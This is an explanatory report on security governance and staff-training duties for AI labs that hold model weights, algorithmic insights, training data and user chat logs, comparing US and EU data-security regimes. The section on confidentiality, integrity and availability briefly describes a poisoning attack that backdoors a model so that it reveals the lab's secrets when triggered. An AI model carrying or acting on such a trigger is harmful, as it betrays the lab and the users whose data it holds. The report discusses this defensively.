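# Security governance and staff training duties for AI labs that hold model weights and user data

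## What AI labs hold, and who might take it

Security governance is how an organisation decides which safeguards to keep, who is responsible for them and who checks that they work. In many fields the law settles part of this. A hospital must document how it protects patient records and train the staff who handle them, and a bank has similar duties towards its customers. Both are custodians, meaning that they hold data or assets whose loss would harm other people and are accountable for guarding them.

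Like hospitals and banks, which have to write down their safeguards and train their staff, AI labs are custodians. A lab here means a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that develops frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. What the public should ask of a lab depends on what it has that somebody might want. The four main assets are the model weights, the know-how behind them, the training data and the records of what users type.

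### The four assets

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it behaves. Much of the discussion about guarding them goes back to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US policy research organisation RAND that drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and the labs. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so a lab that watches its network has some chance of noticing someone copying them. RAND distinguishes five environments in which a lab has to protect the weights: the training run, research on the trained model, the lab's own internal use, the service that customers reach over the internet, and installations that another organisation runs on its own machines.

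Few of the people who work in those places need to read the weights. Most can use the model through an interface that makes copying difficult. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the lab drastically cuts the number of people authorised to access them, for instance to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

A thief who steals a model's weights avoids nearly all the cost of making them, which RAND put at a reported $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. The thief still needs the model's architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights, and computing power to run the model, which costs little per answer. The thief can then use the model without the lab's restrictions or monitoring, so the theft may harm the public as well as the lab. A leak can't be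 reversed, and by RAND's count, one leading model and arguably a second had already leaked by 2024. None of this applies to models whose weights the developer has deliberately published, because anyone can download them.

The know-how is harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's earlier work to algorithmic insights, which are new techniques, methods and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. An insight might be a better architecture, a way of cleaning data at scale or a trick that makes a finished model cheaper to run. It can be in code, design documents, chat messages, slides and people's heads, often several of these at once. Researchers need it, and often so do the engineers who put it into practice. Some insights fill tens of thousands of lines of code, but others are small enough to leak through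 an overheard phone call, including the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design on which today's language models are based.

Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a rival that stole a lab's algorithmic insights could save years. Stolen weights are a working product, whereas a training recipe is of little direct use to someone without the chips, data and engineers to follow it. But an insight can also be reused in later models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that had obtained it before publication could have used it to improve every later model it trained.

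The lab obviously loses here, but whether society loses when general improvements spread is highly contested, as the same researchers acknowledge. A lab cannot make a rival forget what it has learned, but the damage fades as other people find the same idea independently, which may take weeks or years.

Labs scrape much of their training data from public websites or buy it from commercial aggregators, so they often don't hold the only copy. RAND gave this as a reason for concentrating on weights. The data sits in the storage that feeds the training systems, and the teams that collect and filter it need access. A thief who copies a public web page from that storage does its author no new harm, but the training data probably also includes a good deal of private material. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of six US developers,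 which often leave out essential details. It found that all six appear to train on their users' chats by default, that some keep the chats indefinitely, and that four appear to include children's chats. A leak of training data containing these chats would be as permanent for the people who wrote them as a leak of the chats themselves.

Labs also hold user logs, which consist of prompts, answers, uploaded files and account records. These are stored on the systems that run the chat service. Support staff, abuse investigators and engineers may each need some of the logs, but seldom all of them. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, note that logs now reach researchers and public datasets, and that companies retain them under court order and prepare them for advertising.

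Users share a lot of personal information in their conversations with chatbots. Zaman and Garimella collected complete ChatGPT histories from paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found health information in about 21% of 179,057 conversations, and rated 3.62% of the conversations as high or extreme privacy risks because they contained details such as stigmatised conditions, direct identifiers or precise locations. The two studies are not independent, since both draw on the same pool of donors. In both, a language model classified the data, and people with the most to hide may never have volunteered. The percentages are therefore better read as a rough indication of scale than as a measure of ChatGPT's users in general.

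In a survey reported in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), more than 80% of respondents rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, above email and below text messages and phone calls. Participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) often told chatbots things they would not tell another person. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, protects such disclosures when a patient makes them in a clinic but not when a user makes them to a chatbot, and a court can subpoena the chatbot conversation.

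Removing names from user data would only partly limit the damage from a leak. Zaman and Garimella removed the messages in which users stated facts such as their age or gender, then asked a language model to infer age bracket, gender and country from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Inferring a country is far less revealing than identifying a person, and the model misclassified half of the women as men. Still, the test undermines the assumption that a log without explicit identifiers is safe to share.

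A company can quickly change stolen passwords, but it has no comparable remedy once someone copies its model weights or publishes a user's conversation. Most of its protection therefore has to be in place beforehand.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists separate three aims: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see or copy an asset, and a lab loses it when an outsider copies the weights. Integrity means that nobody has altered the asset without permission. An attacker can break it by slipping poisoned examples into the training data, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a version of this attack in which the resulting model later reveals the lab's secrets when someone triggers it. Availability means that people can use the asset when they need it. A criminal gang that encrypts a lab's servers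 for ransom may cut off customers' service without reading any of their chats.

The aims can conflict. Weights would be safest on machines with no outside connection, but customers expect to reach the model over the internet at any hour. Both RAND reports deal almost entirely with confidentiality, so their measures may not be a complete security plan.

### The attackers

To judge its safeguards, a lab needs some idea of whom they have to stop. RAND sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them.

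| Class | Scale of the operation | Budget | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers; more experienced hackers attacking at random |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer resources and real access | Up to $1 million | Major criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
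| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, with state resources | Up to $10 million | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, with state resources | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest |

The classes describe operations, so the same state can appear in more than one row. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only a handful. RAND also defined a security level for each class, SL1 to SL5. In its announcement of the report, RAND (2024) gave the example that an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software a model runs on, while the most capable state might have more than an 80% chance. These figures are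 expert judgements, and the experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about the two state-level classes, whose operations mostly stay secret.

Insiders don't fit neatly into this scheme. An insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access steals, leaks or sabotages, willingly or under pressure. RAND puts insiders in OC3 because defending against them costs about as much as defending against a criminal syndicate, although some of the measures differ. But an insider may be working for an outside attacker, which can bribe or blackmail an employee or get its own candidate hired. A foreign intelligence service that does this combines a state's resources with an employee's access. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted were most concerned about such attacks through staff.

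They also worried about staff who give away information without meaning to, in a conference talk or over a drink. They thought even an OC1 amateur could use several openings, including exposed login details and badly configured systems, because these weaknesses come from the defender's own habits. An internal coding assistant with access to the whole codebase creates a newer opening, since it may show an employee material he has no authority to see, even when nobody is disloyal.

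### Four duties and five views

The legal duties in question come down to four, and a small clinic is enough to illustrate them.

A written security programme is a custodian's record of its risk assessments, security controls, responsibilities and review dates. A security control is a specific safeguard whose presence someone can check, such as a lock or disk encryption. The clinic's programme might record that patient files are stored on one server and three laptops, that each has an encrypted disk, and that the practice manager is responsible for all of them.

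Staff training teaches the people who handle an asset how to do so safely and what to report. At the clinic, the receptionist practises refusing to read test results to a caller who claims to be the patient's husband.

In an audit, someone who doesn't run the controls checks that they exist and work. For example, an auditor might compare a clinic's list of logins with its payroll and find that a nurse who left in March can still open the files.

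Regular updating means revising the programme, training and checks as threats, technology and the organisation change. For example, when a clinic starts taking bookings online, its manager reassesses the risks and shows staff what a fake booking message looks like.

That leaves the questions of who writes the requirements and what happens to a custodian that ignores them. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared seven US security regimes, including those for nuclear, chemical and health care organisations. They concluded that a regime needs a capable overseer, clear requirements, verification and enforcement, and that security gaps are more frequent where any of these is weak.

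People disagree about nearly all of the security duties AI labs should have. Some regard a lab as a custodian like any other and would apply ordinary data-security law. Others would match the strength of the safeguards to the attacker a lab must withstand, along the lines of RAND's levels. Many developers prefer to set their own measures in safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie safeguards to what their models can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Supporters of government standards want a public authority to write the requirements, inspect the labs and penalise failures. Opponents of strict security argue that the harm to research, openness and competition would outweigh the benefits. Which view is right depends largely on whether training and audits prevent breaches,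 what the known break-ins show about how labs lose what they hold, and how much harm a theft would do.

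## The case for ordinary data-security law

Most of what an AI lab must do to stay secure is ordinary. It has to know which machines hold sensitive files, limit who can open them, withdraw access when people leave, fix known security flaws and detect intruders. Hospitals and mortgage lenders have to do the same, and already answer to regulators for it. People who see a lab as like any other holder of sensitive data conclude that legislatures should extend these existing rules to labs instead of writing a separate code for a handful of AI companies.

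The simplest argument for applying ordinary data-security law to AI labs is equal treatment. A clinic has a legal duty to guard what a patient says about a stigmatised illness, and the patient is harmed just as much if the same words leak from a chatbot company. Zaman and Hoque found health information in about a fifth of donated ChatGPT conversations, which suggests that chatbot companies hold a lot of the same kind of information as clinics.

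Another argument is that criminals and amateurs far outnumber intelligence services, and they often get in through stolen passwords, forgotten accounts and unpatched software. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted warned of similar weaknesses at labs, and general data-security law is largely about fixing them.

Regulators have also had years to find and correct faults in the general rules. *Amended Cybersecurity Regulation* (2024), a presentation by the New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS), describes the department's 2017 rule as the first in the nation and the model for several others, including the federal Safeguards Rule for financial firms. The department is praising its own work, but the federal passage on penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) does follow New York's original wording closely. Both versions let a firm skip the yearly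 test if it monitored its systems continuously.

New York has since dropped that alternative. NYDFS's *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023) requires a penetration test every year, from both inside and outside the network. It also changed the yearly declaration to the regulator, in which firms used to certify only that they complied. A firm that falls materially short must now say so, list the sections it breached and give a timetable for repairs.

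A new code for labs would start without this history. Its drafters would have to define a frontier model, which general law can avoid. The government would also have to find people able to check compliance with the new code, whereas auditors and compliance staff who know the general rules are already at work.

### What the rules require

The main data-security rules cover different organizations. The HIPAA Security Rule, which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces, applies to health care providers, health insurers and the contractors who handle their records. The Safeguards Rule of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, applies to mortgage lenders, tax preparers and other financial firms that are not banks. New York's Part 500 rule covers banks, insurers and other firms that the state's financial regulator licenses.

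In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers nearly every organisation that handles personal data. The NIS2 directive, which member states write into national law, covers sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. California's cybersecurity audit regulations apply across industries to businesses that handle a lot of personal data.

| Regime | Who trains, and how often | Check on the controls | Who signs or answers | Records | Deadline for reporting a breach |
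|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Security Rule | All staff, including managers; no set interval | Periodic evaluation | A named security official; no yearly signature | 6 years | 60 days to patients, and to HHS if the breach affects 500 or more |
| FTC Safeguards Rule | All staff; updates as risks change | Yearly penetration test and six-monthly vulnerability assessment, or continuous monitoring | A "Qualified Individual", who reports to the board at least yearly | No period in section 314.4 | 30 days to the FTC, if the breach involves 500 or more consumers |
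| New York Part 500 | All staff, at least yearly | Yearly penetration test; independent audits at the largest firms | The highest-ranking executive and the security chief, by 15 April | 5 years | 72 hours to the regulator |
| GDPR | Staff who handle personal data; no set interval | Regular testing | The organisation, which must be able to demonstrate compliance | No fixed period | 72 hours to the regulator, where feasible |
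| NIS2 | Members of the management body; regular training encouraged for other staff | Regular assessment of whether the measures work | The management body, whose members may be liable | No fixed period | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 for a fuller notice, a month for the final report |
| California audit regulations | Training is one of the items the auditor assesses | Yearly independent audit, phased in from 2028 | A senior executive, by 1 April | 5 years | 30 days to residents, under a separate state law |

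The written programme starts with a risk assessment. Under section 164.308 of eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*, the US government's online text of the HIPAA rule, the assessment must be "accurate and thorough". Section 164.316 requires the custodian to put its policies in writing and to record every assessment or action that the rule requires it to document. It must keep each document for six years from the day it was created or the day it last applied, whichever is later. New York's requirements are more detailed: a senior officer or the board must approve the security policy every year, and the policy must address 15 areas where they apply, from asset inventories to the management of suppliers. GDPR Article 5(2) requires an organisation to be able to show that it complied. The article prescribes no particular document, but compliance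 is hard to show without one.

The training duties cover almost everyone but specify little about content. HIPAA explicitly includes management but doesn't state how often training must take place. New York requires yearly training that covers social engineering (attacks that work by deceiving people) and reflects the risks in the firm's own assessment. GDPR Article 39 addresses training indirectly, by giving the data protection officer, whom only some organisations must appoint, the task of monitoring staff training and the related audits.

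NIS2 Article 20 requires members of an organisation's management body to take training that enables them to identify risks and judge security practices. For employees, it only requires governments to encourage similar training. The managers must also approve the security measures and oversee their introduction. Awareness training for junior staff cannot replace these duties, because even a careful junior employee has no power to fund a new logging system.

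The regimes differ most on audits. HIPAA requires a periodic evaluation, which the custodian may carry out itself. New York requires audits only of "class A" companies. These have at least $20 million in yearly revenue, counting affiliates' revenue only from business in the state. They must also have, across the whole group, either more than 2,000 employees or more than $1 billion in yearly revenue. Their auditors may be employees if the company cannot influence their decisions.

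California has gone further by requiring some businesses to complete cybersecurity audits, the first such duty in a general state privacy law, according to Faegre Drinker's *Cybersecurity Audits Under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)*. The duty covers businesses that earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information, as Loeb & Loeb's *California Privacy Regulations Requiring Cybersecurity Audits and Risk Assessments* (2025) explains. It also covers businesses with revenue above roughly $25 million that handle a large volume of data, which Alston & Bird (2026) give as the personal information of at least 250,000 consumers or households in a year, or the sensitive information of at least 50,000 consumers. Businesses with more than $100 million in revenue must finish their first report by 1 April 2028, those with $50 million to $100 million by 1 April 2029,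 and smaller ones by April 2030.

In California, the auditor may not have designed or run anything under review, and an internal auditor must report through a line separate from the security team, according to BDO's *California CCPA Cybersecurity Audit Requirement*. An executive attests, under penalty of perjury, that the audit took place and that the business did not influence the auditor, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *California Adopts Regulations on Cybersecurity Audits*. The executive can therefore sign truthfully even if the audit found serious faults, whereas an executive in New York certifies that the firm materially complied with the rule.

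Data-security rules can require updates on a fixed schedule, in response to changes, or both. New York requires a firm to review its risk assessment and everyone's access rights at least once a year, and to revise the assessment sooner if a change in its business or technology materially alters the risk. HIPAA sets no annual deadline but requires revision when conditions change.

The reporting deadlines in the table are not directly comparable because they start at different points. New York's 72 hours begin when the firm determines that a reportable incident has occurred, while the GDPR Article 33 deadline runs from when the organisation becomes aware of a breach. Article 33 also exempts breaches unlikely to put people at risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches. New York also requires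 notice of any ransom payment within 24 hours.

### A year under the Safeguards Rule

A hypothetical mortgage lender can illustrate the duties. It has 60 employees and files on 20,000 customers, so the whole rule applies to it, whereas firms with fewer than 5,000 customers are exempt from some parts. The lender follows the current text in eCFR's *§ 314.4 Elements*.

In January the lender's Qualified Individual, its head of IT, writes the risk assessment. She has to set criteria for ranking the risks, judge whether existing controls are adequate and decide whether to reduce or accept each risk. She puts stolen passwords at the top, because the loan officers work from home, and burglary near the bottom, because the office laptops are encrypted.

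She spends February reviewing access. She finds that every loan officer can open every customer's file, although each needs only a few hundred, so she narrows their permissions. She also confirms that nobody can log in with a password alone. The rule requires multi-factor authentication (a further proof of identity, such as a physical key) unless she approves an equally secure alternative in writing.

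The lender has no continuous monitoring, so in March it pays an outside firm for the yearly penetration test. It also runs the first of its two vulnerability assessments, which are searches for publicly known flaws. The testers get in through an old server that customers once used to upload payslips. The head of IT shuts the server down and records what she did.

Staff training follows in April. The rule sets no interval, but this lender chose to train everyone yearly and new employees in their first week. Most of the session covers fake login pages, because the content has to reflect the risks in the January assessment.

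In June the lender switches to a new electronic signature service. It has to choose a supplier that can protect the data, write the safeguards into the contract and reassess the supplier from time to time. The switch is also a material change to the lender's operations, so the IT team runs an extra vulnerability assessment. In September the team completes the second scheduled assessment. It also deletes a batch of old loan applications, because the lender must normally dispose of customer information within two years of last using it to serve the customer.

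On 6 October a loan officer notices that a stranger has been reading his mailbox, which contains unencrypted bank statements from 640 customers. He doesn't tell the head of IT until the 9th. The 30 days run from the 6th, because the rule treats the firm as knowing whatever any employee knows, except for the person who committed the breach. The lender must therefore notify the FTC by 5 November, and state law may require it to tell the customers sooner. Afterwards it revises its incident response plan.

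She gives the board her written report at its December meeting. It covers the state of the programme, the lender's compliance, the test results, the new supplier, the October breach and the changes she recommends, including stopping customers from emailing their statements. She uses the report as the starting point for her next risk assessment.

A conscientious firm would probably do much of this even if the law didn't require it. The rule adds deadlines and a named person, and it keeps the board from later claiming ignorance. But the testers the lender hired were the only outsiders who had to look at the programme, and the FTC would probably see the paperwork only if the breach or a complaint led it to investigate.

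### What an FTC order adds

The FTC also acts against companies that no sector rule covers, because federal law forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. A company that promises strong security but neglects it may have engaged in both.

The FTC's case against Drizly, an alcohol delivery company, shows how basic security failures can be. The FTC said in 2022 that Drizly had given an executive access to its code repositories for a one-day hackathon in 2018 and never withdrawn it. In 2020, an intruder logged in with a password the executive had reused elsewhere, found credentials for the company's databases and took information on about 2.5 million customers. The FTC also alleged that Drizly lacked adequate written security standards and had not trained its staff, including engineers, to follow the ones it had.

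A data-security order turns general expectations into duties for one company. A typical order lasts 20 years and requires the company to run a written security programme, undergo an independent assessment every two years, have a senior officer certify compliance every year and report later incidents. Drizly's order also required the company to destroy data it did not need, and it binds the chief executive if he runs another company that collects information from more than 25,000 people.

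A company that violates an FTC order can also face penalties of more than $50,000 per violation, although the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. In 2022, Twitter agreed to pay $150 million to settle allegations that it had violated a 2011 order.

FTC data-security orders are the closest that general US consumer law comes to long-term supervision of a company's security. Their weakness is that the FTC usually seeks one after the data has been lost. Supporters of general rules would answer that each order also serves as a warning to other companies, but that helps little when the first loss is irreversible, as it would be with model weights.

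### What certificates cover

Many companies already pay for private audits because their customers insist on them, and two kinds dominate.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company seeking certification chooses which parts of its business to include, assesses the risks there and decides how to treat them. It compares its choices with a reference list of 93 controls and justifies each omission. An outside certification body then checks that the management system meets the standard. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) describes full certification every three years, with a surveillance audit in each year between.

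SOC 2 is an American accounting product in which a company describes its system and controls, and an independent accounting firm gives an opinion on them against published criteria. The criteria always include security, while availability, confidentiality, processing integrity and privacy are optional. For a Type 1 report, the accountants assess whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. For a Type 2 report, they also assess whether the controls worked over a period, often six months or a year, which makes it much more informative. Strictly speaking, no company is SOC 2 certified, because the result is an opinion with the exceptions listed. Companies usually show the report only to customers who agree to keep it confidential.

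Both audits can catch the sort of lapse that led to Drizly's breach. An accountant might, for example, sample 25 departed employees and find that four can still log in. But neither audit shows that a company could withstand a particular attacker, and both depend heavily on scope. A firm can earn an ISO certificate for its customer service platform while leaving its research computers out of scope, and a buyer who sees only the logo on the firm's website won't know they were left out.

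Regulators can accept audits that companies have already commissioned for other purposes. California's rules allow this if the audit meets the state's standard, according to Faegre Drinker. This cuts compliance costs for a company that already has to satisfy several regulatory regimes and its own customers.

### "Reasonable" security and fixed lists

Most data-security law requires "reasonable" or "appropriate" security. Under HIPAA, a custodian must weigh its size and complexity, its technical capabilities, the cost of a measure, and the probability and seriousness of the risk. GDPR Article 32 has a similar list and adds the state of the art, so the required level of security rises as better protection becomes available.

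US courts have a rough formula for reasonable care, from a 1947 judgment about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is careless if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L:

B < P × L

The formula shows why the standard for reasonable security changes, although regulators don't calculate it this way. Suppose a lab could spend $2 million a year on a measure that cuts the yearly chance of losing its weights from 3% to 1%. The measure is worth its cost if the loss would exceed $100 million, because 2% of $100 million is $2 million. RAND put the cost of making GPT-4 at $78 million, so a lab that counted only its own outlay might decline the measure. If it also had to count the harm to other people, it could easily decide differently.

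It therefore matters whose losses the law includes. GDPR Article 32 refers to the risk to people's rights and freedoms. New York's definition of a risk assessment covers risks to customers, other organisations and critical infrastructure as well as to the firm.

A flexible standard gives a custodian room to make excuses, and HIPAA limits this by requiring written reasons. It labels each detailed measure "required" or "addressable". Encrypting stored records is addressable, so a clinic must assess whether encryption is reasonable in its circumstances. If the clinic decides that it isn't, it must write down why and adopt an equivalent alternative if that is reasonable.

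Vague requirements can also fail in court. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because the order required reasonable security without specifying what that involved. The FTC has since written more specific orders.

A fixed list of requirements is easier to obey and audit. New York's Part 500 requires multi-factor authentication for anyone who uses any of a firm's systems, a duty that took full effect on 1 November 2025. An auditor can check this quickly, although the security chief may approve an equally secure substitute in writing. But fixed lists can go out of date, as when the 2017 version of Part 500 gave a text message to a mobile phone as an example of an acceptable second proof of identity. Criminals had already learned to take over phone numbers by then, and the 2023 amendment removed the example.

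HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information*, a proposal published on 6 January 2025, would move health care much closer to a fixed list of required security measures. It would make nearly all the addressable measures compulsory and require encryption, multi-factor authentication, a yearly compliance audit, a yearly penetration test and vulnerability scans every six months. Health care organisations objected to the cost. HHS estimated it at about $9 billion in the first year and roughly $6 billion in each of the next four, according to Coalfire's *The HIPAA Security Rule Update Is Delayed to July 2027*. The department received nearly 5,000 comments on the proposal.

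Even this list includes terms whose meaning can change over time. It would require encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" and passwords that follow "current authoritative source recommendations". The EHR Association, which represents makers of health record software, complained in *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) that HHS had neither defined these sources nor named any. The department presumably wanted to avoid what happened to New York's text messages, but the flexible wording reduces the certainty that makes a list attractive.

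The proposal isn't law, and the older text remains in force. HHS had planned to finish the proposal in May 2026, then moved it to its "long-term actions" with a projected date of July 2027, as McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reported. According to LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, that label means a department expects no regulatory action within 12 months. In late November 2026, after HHS had finished a separate revision of HIPAA's privacy rule, National Law Review's *Focus on Access to PHI* still projected July 2027 for the security rule.

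The delay weakens the claim that general rules stay current on their own. The HIPAA Security Rule dates from 2003, and the pending revision would be its first major one in more than ten years, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. Nearly the whole history of large language models falls within that period. The rule's flexible wording has probably kept it usable, since a custodian must respond to new threats even if HHS has not amended the text. New York's shorter gap, from 2017 to 2023, suggests that a regulator that oversees one sector and firmly controls its own rule can move faster.

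### Rules written for personal data

An obvious objection is that legislators wrote these rules to stop identity theft and embarrassment. Nobody drafting HIPAA had to worry about a foreign government that would spend years trying to copy a single file. Under FTC guidance on the Safeguards Rule, for example, one aim of a security programme is to prevent unauthorised access that could cause "substantial harm or inconvenience to any customer". But a lab's customers may notice nothing if a spy steals its model weights.

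States do want personal data, so part of the objection rests on a false distinction. In 2017 intruders took records on about 147 million people from Equifax, a US credit bureau, and in 2020 American prosecutors charged four members of the Chinese military with the theft. Equifax was subject to the Safeguards Rule at the time. The intruders used a publicly known software flaw that the company still hadn't fixed months after being warned about it. Vulnerability assessments are meant to find such flaws.

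The case complicates both sides' arguments. A state operation succeeded because the company neglected ordinary security, so ordinary duties might have stopped it or at least made it harder. But the company was already subject to a security rule and lost the data anyway. That rule was vaguer then, since the FTC added the testing intervals and most of the other details only in 2021. Judging whether the stricter version prevents breaches requires evidence about training and audits in general.

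New York already protects business secrets more strongly. Part 500 covers "nonpublic information", which includes personal data and any business information whose theft or alteration would materially harm the firm's business, operations or security. Model weights would easily fit that description. Labs fall outside the rule only because the department doesn't license them. NIS2 is broader in another way, because it protects the systems a service depends on, whatever data they contain.

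The duty to assess risk also varies with the likely attacker. A small lender can reasonably treat foreign intelligence services as a remote concern, but an honest assessment by a company that holds frontier weights would have to address state hackers and bribed employees under any of these rules. A regulator could fault an assessment that ignored them, even without an AI-specific provision.

General law is weakest against the most capable attackers. Its standard of "reasonable" security takes cost into account, so a court could well find that a company behaved reasonably even though it lost its weights to an operation in OC5, RAND's top class. A yearly penetration test by a small commercial team provides little evidence that a company could withstand such an attack. Assurance against one requires rules that specify the kind of attacker, and probably help from a government that knows how such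 attackers work.

Supporters can concede this and keep most of their case, because a lab that fails to close old accounts has no chance of stopping an intelligence service either. The general duties fit user logs almost as they stand. HIPAA, the GDPR and the Safeguards Rule do not cover weights and algorithmic insights, because each protects only information about people. A legislature could remove that limit by redefining what a custodian must protect, as New York did for financial firms in 2017, without changing the duties themselves.

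## How data-security law applies to chat logs and training data

General data-security duties suit chat logs well, but whether they apply to a lab depends on where its users live, how big it is, which contracts it has signed and what it has promised.

### Which rules apply to a lab

The GDPR has the widest scope. It applies to any company that offers a service to people in the EU, wherever the company is based, so OpenAI had to comply from the day it let Europeans use ChatGPT. It also covers personal data that a lab scrapes from public websites, since it has no general exception for published information. A company that neglects data security can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

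California's privacy law exempts most information that people have made public, so it covers a lab's chat logs but not much of its scraped text. Any company with a popular chatbot exceeds the revenue and data-volume thresholds for the state's yearly audit, but one that sells only to a few hundred businesses might not.

HIPAA applies to a lab only when the lab handles patient records for a hospital, insurer or other covered organisation, normally under a contract called a business associate agreement. The lab must then comply with the Security Rule itself, and HHS can penalise it for violations. HIPAA does not cover the chatbot the lab offers to the public.

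In the US, the FTC's power over unfair or deceptive practices covers everything else, and it applies to companies of any size. A lab that promises to delete chats within 30 days and keeps them for years has probably deceived its users. The FTC is using this power against Hims and Hers, a telehealth company. According to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Blog Updates* (2026), the complaint alleges that the company shared customers' health information with Meta, Snap and others despite its assurances of privacy. But a lab that promises very little is hard to accuse of deception, and to call its practices unfair, the FTC has to show substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid.

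### The same question in a hospital and in a chatbot

Suppose a pregnant woman in Ohio uses her hospital's patient portal to ask whether she should stop taking her antidepressant. The portal uses an AI lab's model to draft replies for the nurses. That evening she asks the same lab's consumer chatbot the same question. The same model may process both questions in the same data centre.

HIPAA protects the hospital's copy of the patient's information. The hospital and the lab must both assess the risks to that copy and train the staff who handle it. If an intruder reads it, the lab must tell the hospital, and the hospital must tell the patient within 60 days.

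No federal law sets a security standard in advance for the chatbot's copy of her question about antidepressants. The FTC could investigate after a leak, but she might never hear about the leak. Ohio's breach law covers names combined with Social Security, driving licence or financial account numbers, so it doesn't cover her question. A separate FTC rule on health apps covers health records that can combine several sources, so it might help if the chatbot also drew on her medical records or fitness tracker. It probably doesn't cover a question typed into an ordinary chat.

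This gap exists mainly in American law. If she lived in Munich, the GDPR would cover both copies as health data, which gets extra protection.

### Why chat logs are hard to protect

A hospital database keeps a diagnosis in a labelled field, so the hospital can encrypt that field or hide it from the billing department. Chat logs don't label sensitive information this way. A sentence about an abortion may appear between a recipe and a spreadsheet formula, and the lab can find it only by having a person or a model read the text. Users also write about other people. If a user pastes in her sister's messages to ask how to reply, the lab then holds the sister's words, and the sister has no account she can delete to remove them.

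Some staff have to read chats. Labs check conversations for fraud, malware and threats, and OpenAI said in August 2025 that when users appear to be planning to harm others, it sends their chats to human reviewers, who may refer cases to the police. Reviewers need readable text, so labs can't use the end-to-end encryption that keeps some messaging companies from reading their users' messages. Reviewers also see some of the most sensitive chats, so an outsider who bribes or tricks one gets unusually valuable access. A lab can limit this risk by showing reviewers only flagged conversations, hiding account details and recording which chats each reviewer opens.

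King and colleagues examined six developers and found that all of them appear to train on users' chats by default. This training creates further copies, because the lab copies selected chats to the training team's storage and sometimes sends them to contractors who grade answers. If a user later deletes a chat, the lab has to find every copy, and it can't easily remove the chat from a model already trained on it.

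Labs can also store chats for much longer when they use them for training. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would keep chats for up to five years if the user allowed training, and for 30 days otherwise. Google's privacy notice for its Gemini app said in 2025 that chats seen by human reviewers could stay on its systems for up to three years, even if the user deleted them.

### Retention as a security decision

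A thief can take only what the lab still has. If users send about the same amount of text every day, the stock of chats S is the daily volume r multiplied by the number of days T for which the lab keeps them:

S = r × T

A lab that keeps chats for three years holds about 36 times as much chat data as one that keeps them for 30 days, and a single break-in could expose all of it. The GDPR and California's privacy law both forbid companies from keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires, but neither sets a specific time limit.

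However, a lab doesn't fully control how long it keeps chat logs. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in May 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. Willison (2025) noted in *5th June 2025* that the order covered temporary chats and the answers paying customers received through the API, which connects other companies' software to the model. OpenAI had previously kept those API answers for 30 days.

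OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy commitments, but its policy already allowed it to keep deleted chats when the law required. District judge Sidney Stein pointed to a similar exception in the user agreement when he rejected the company's objections, according to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*.

OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) reports that the company stored the preserved chats in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open. The order did not affect business customers with "zero data retention" agreements, because OpenAI never stored their prompts or answers.

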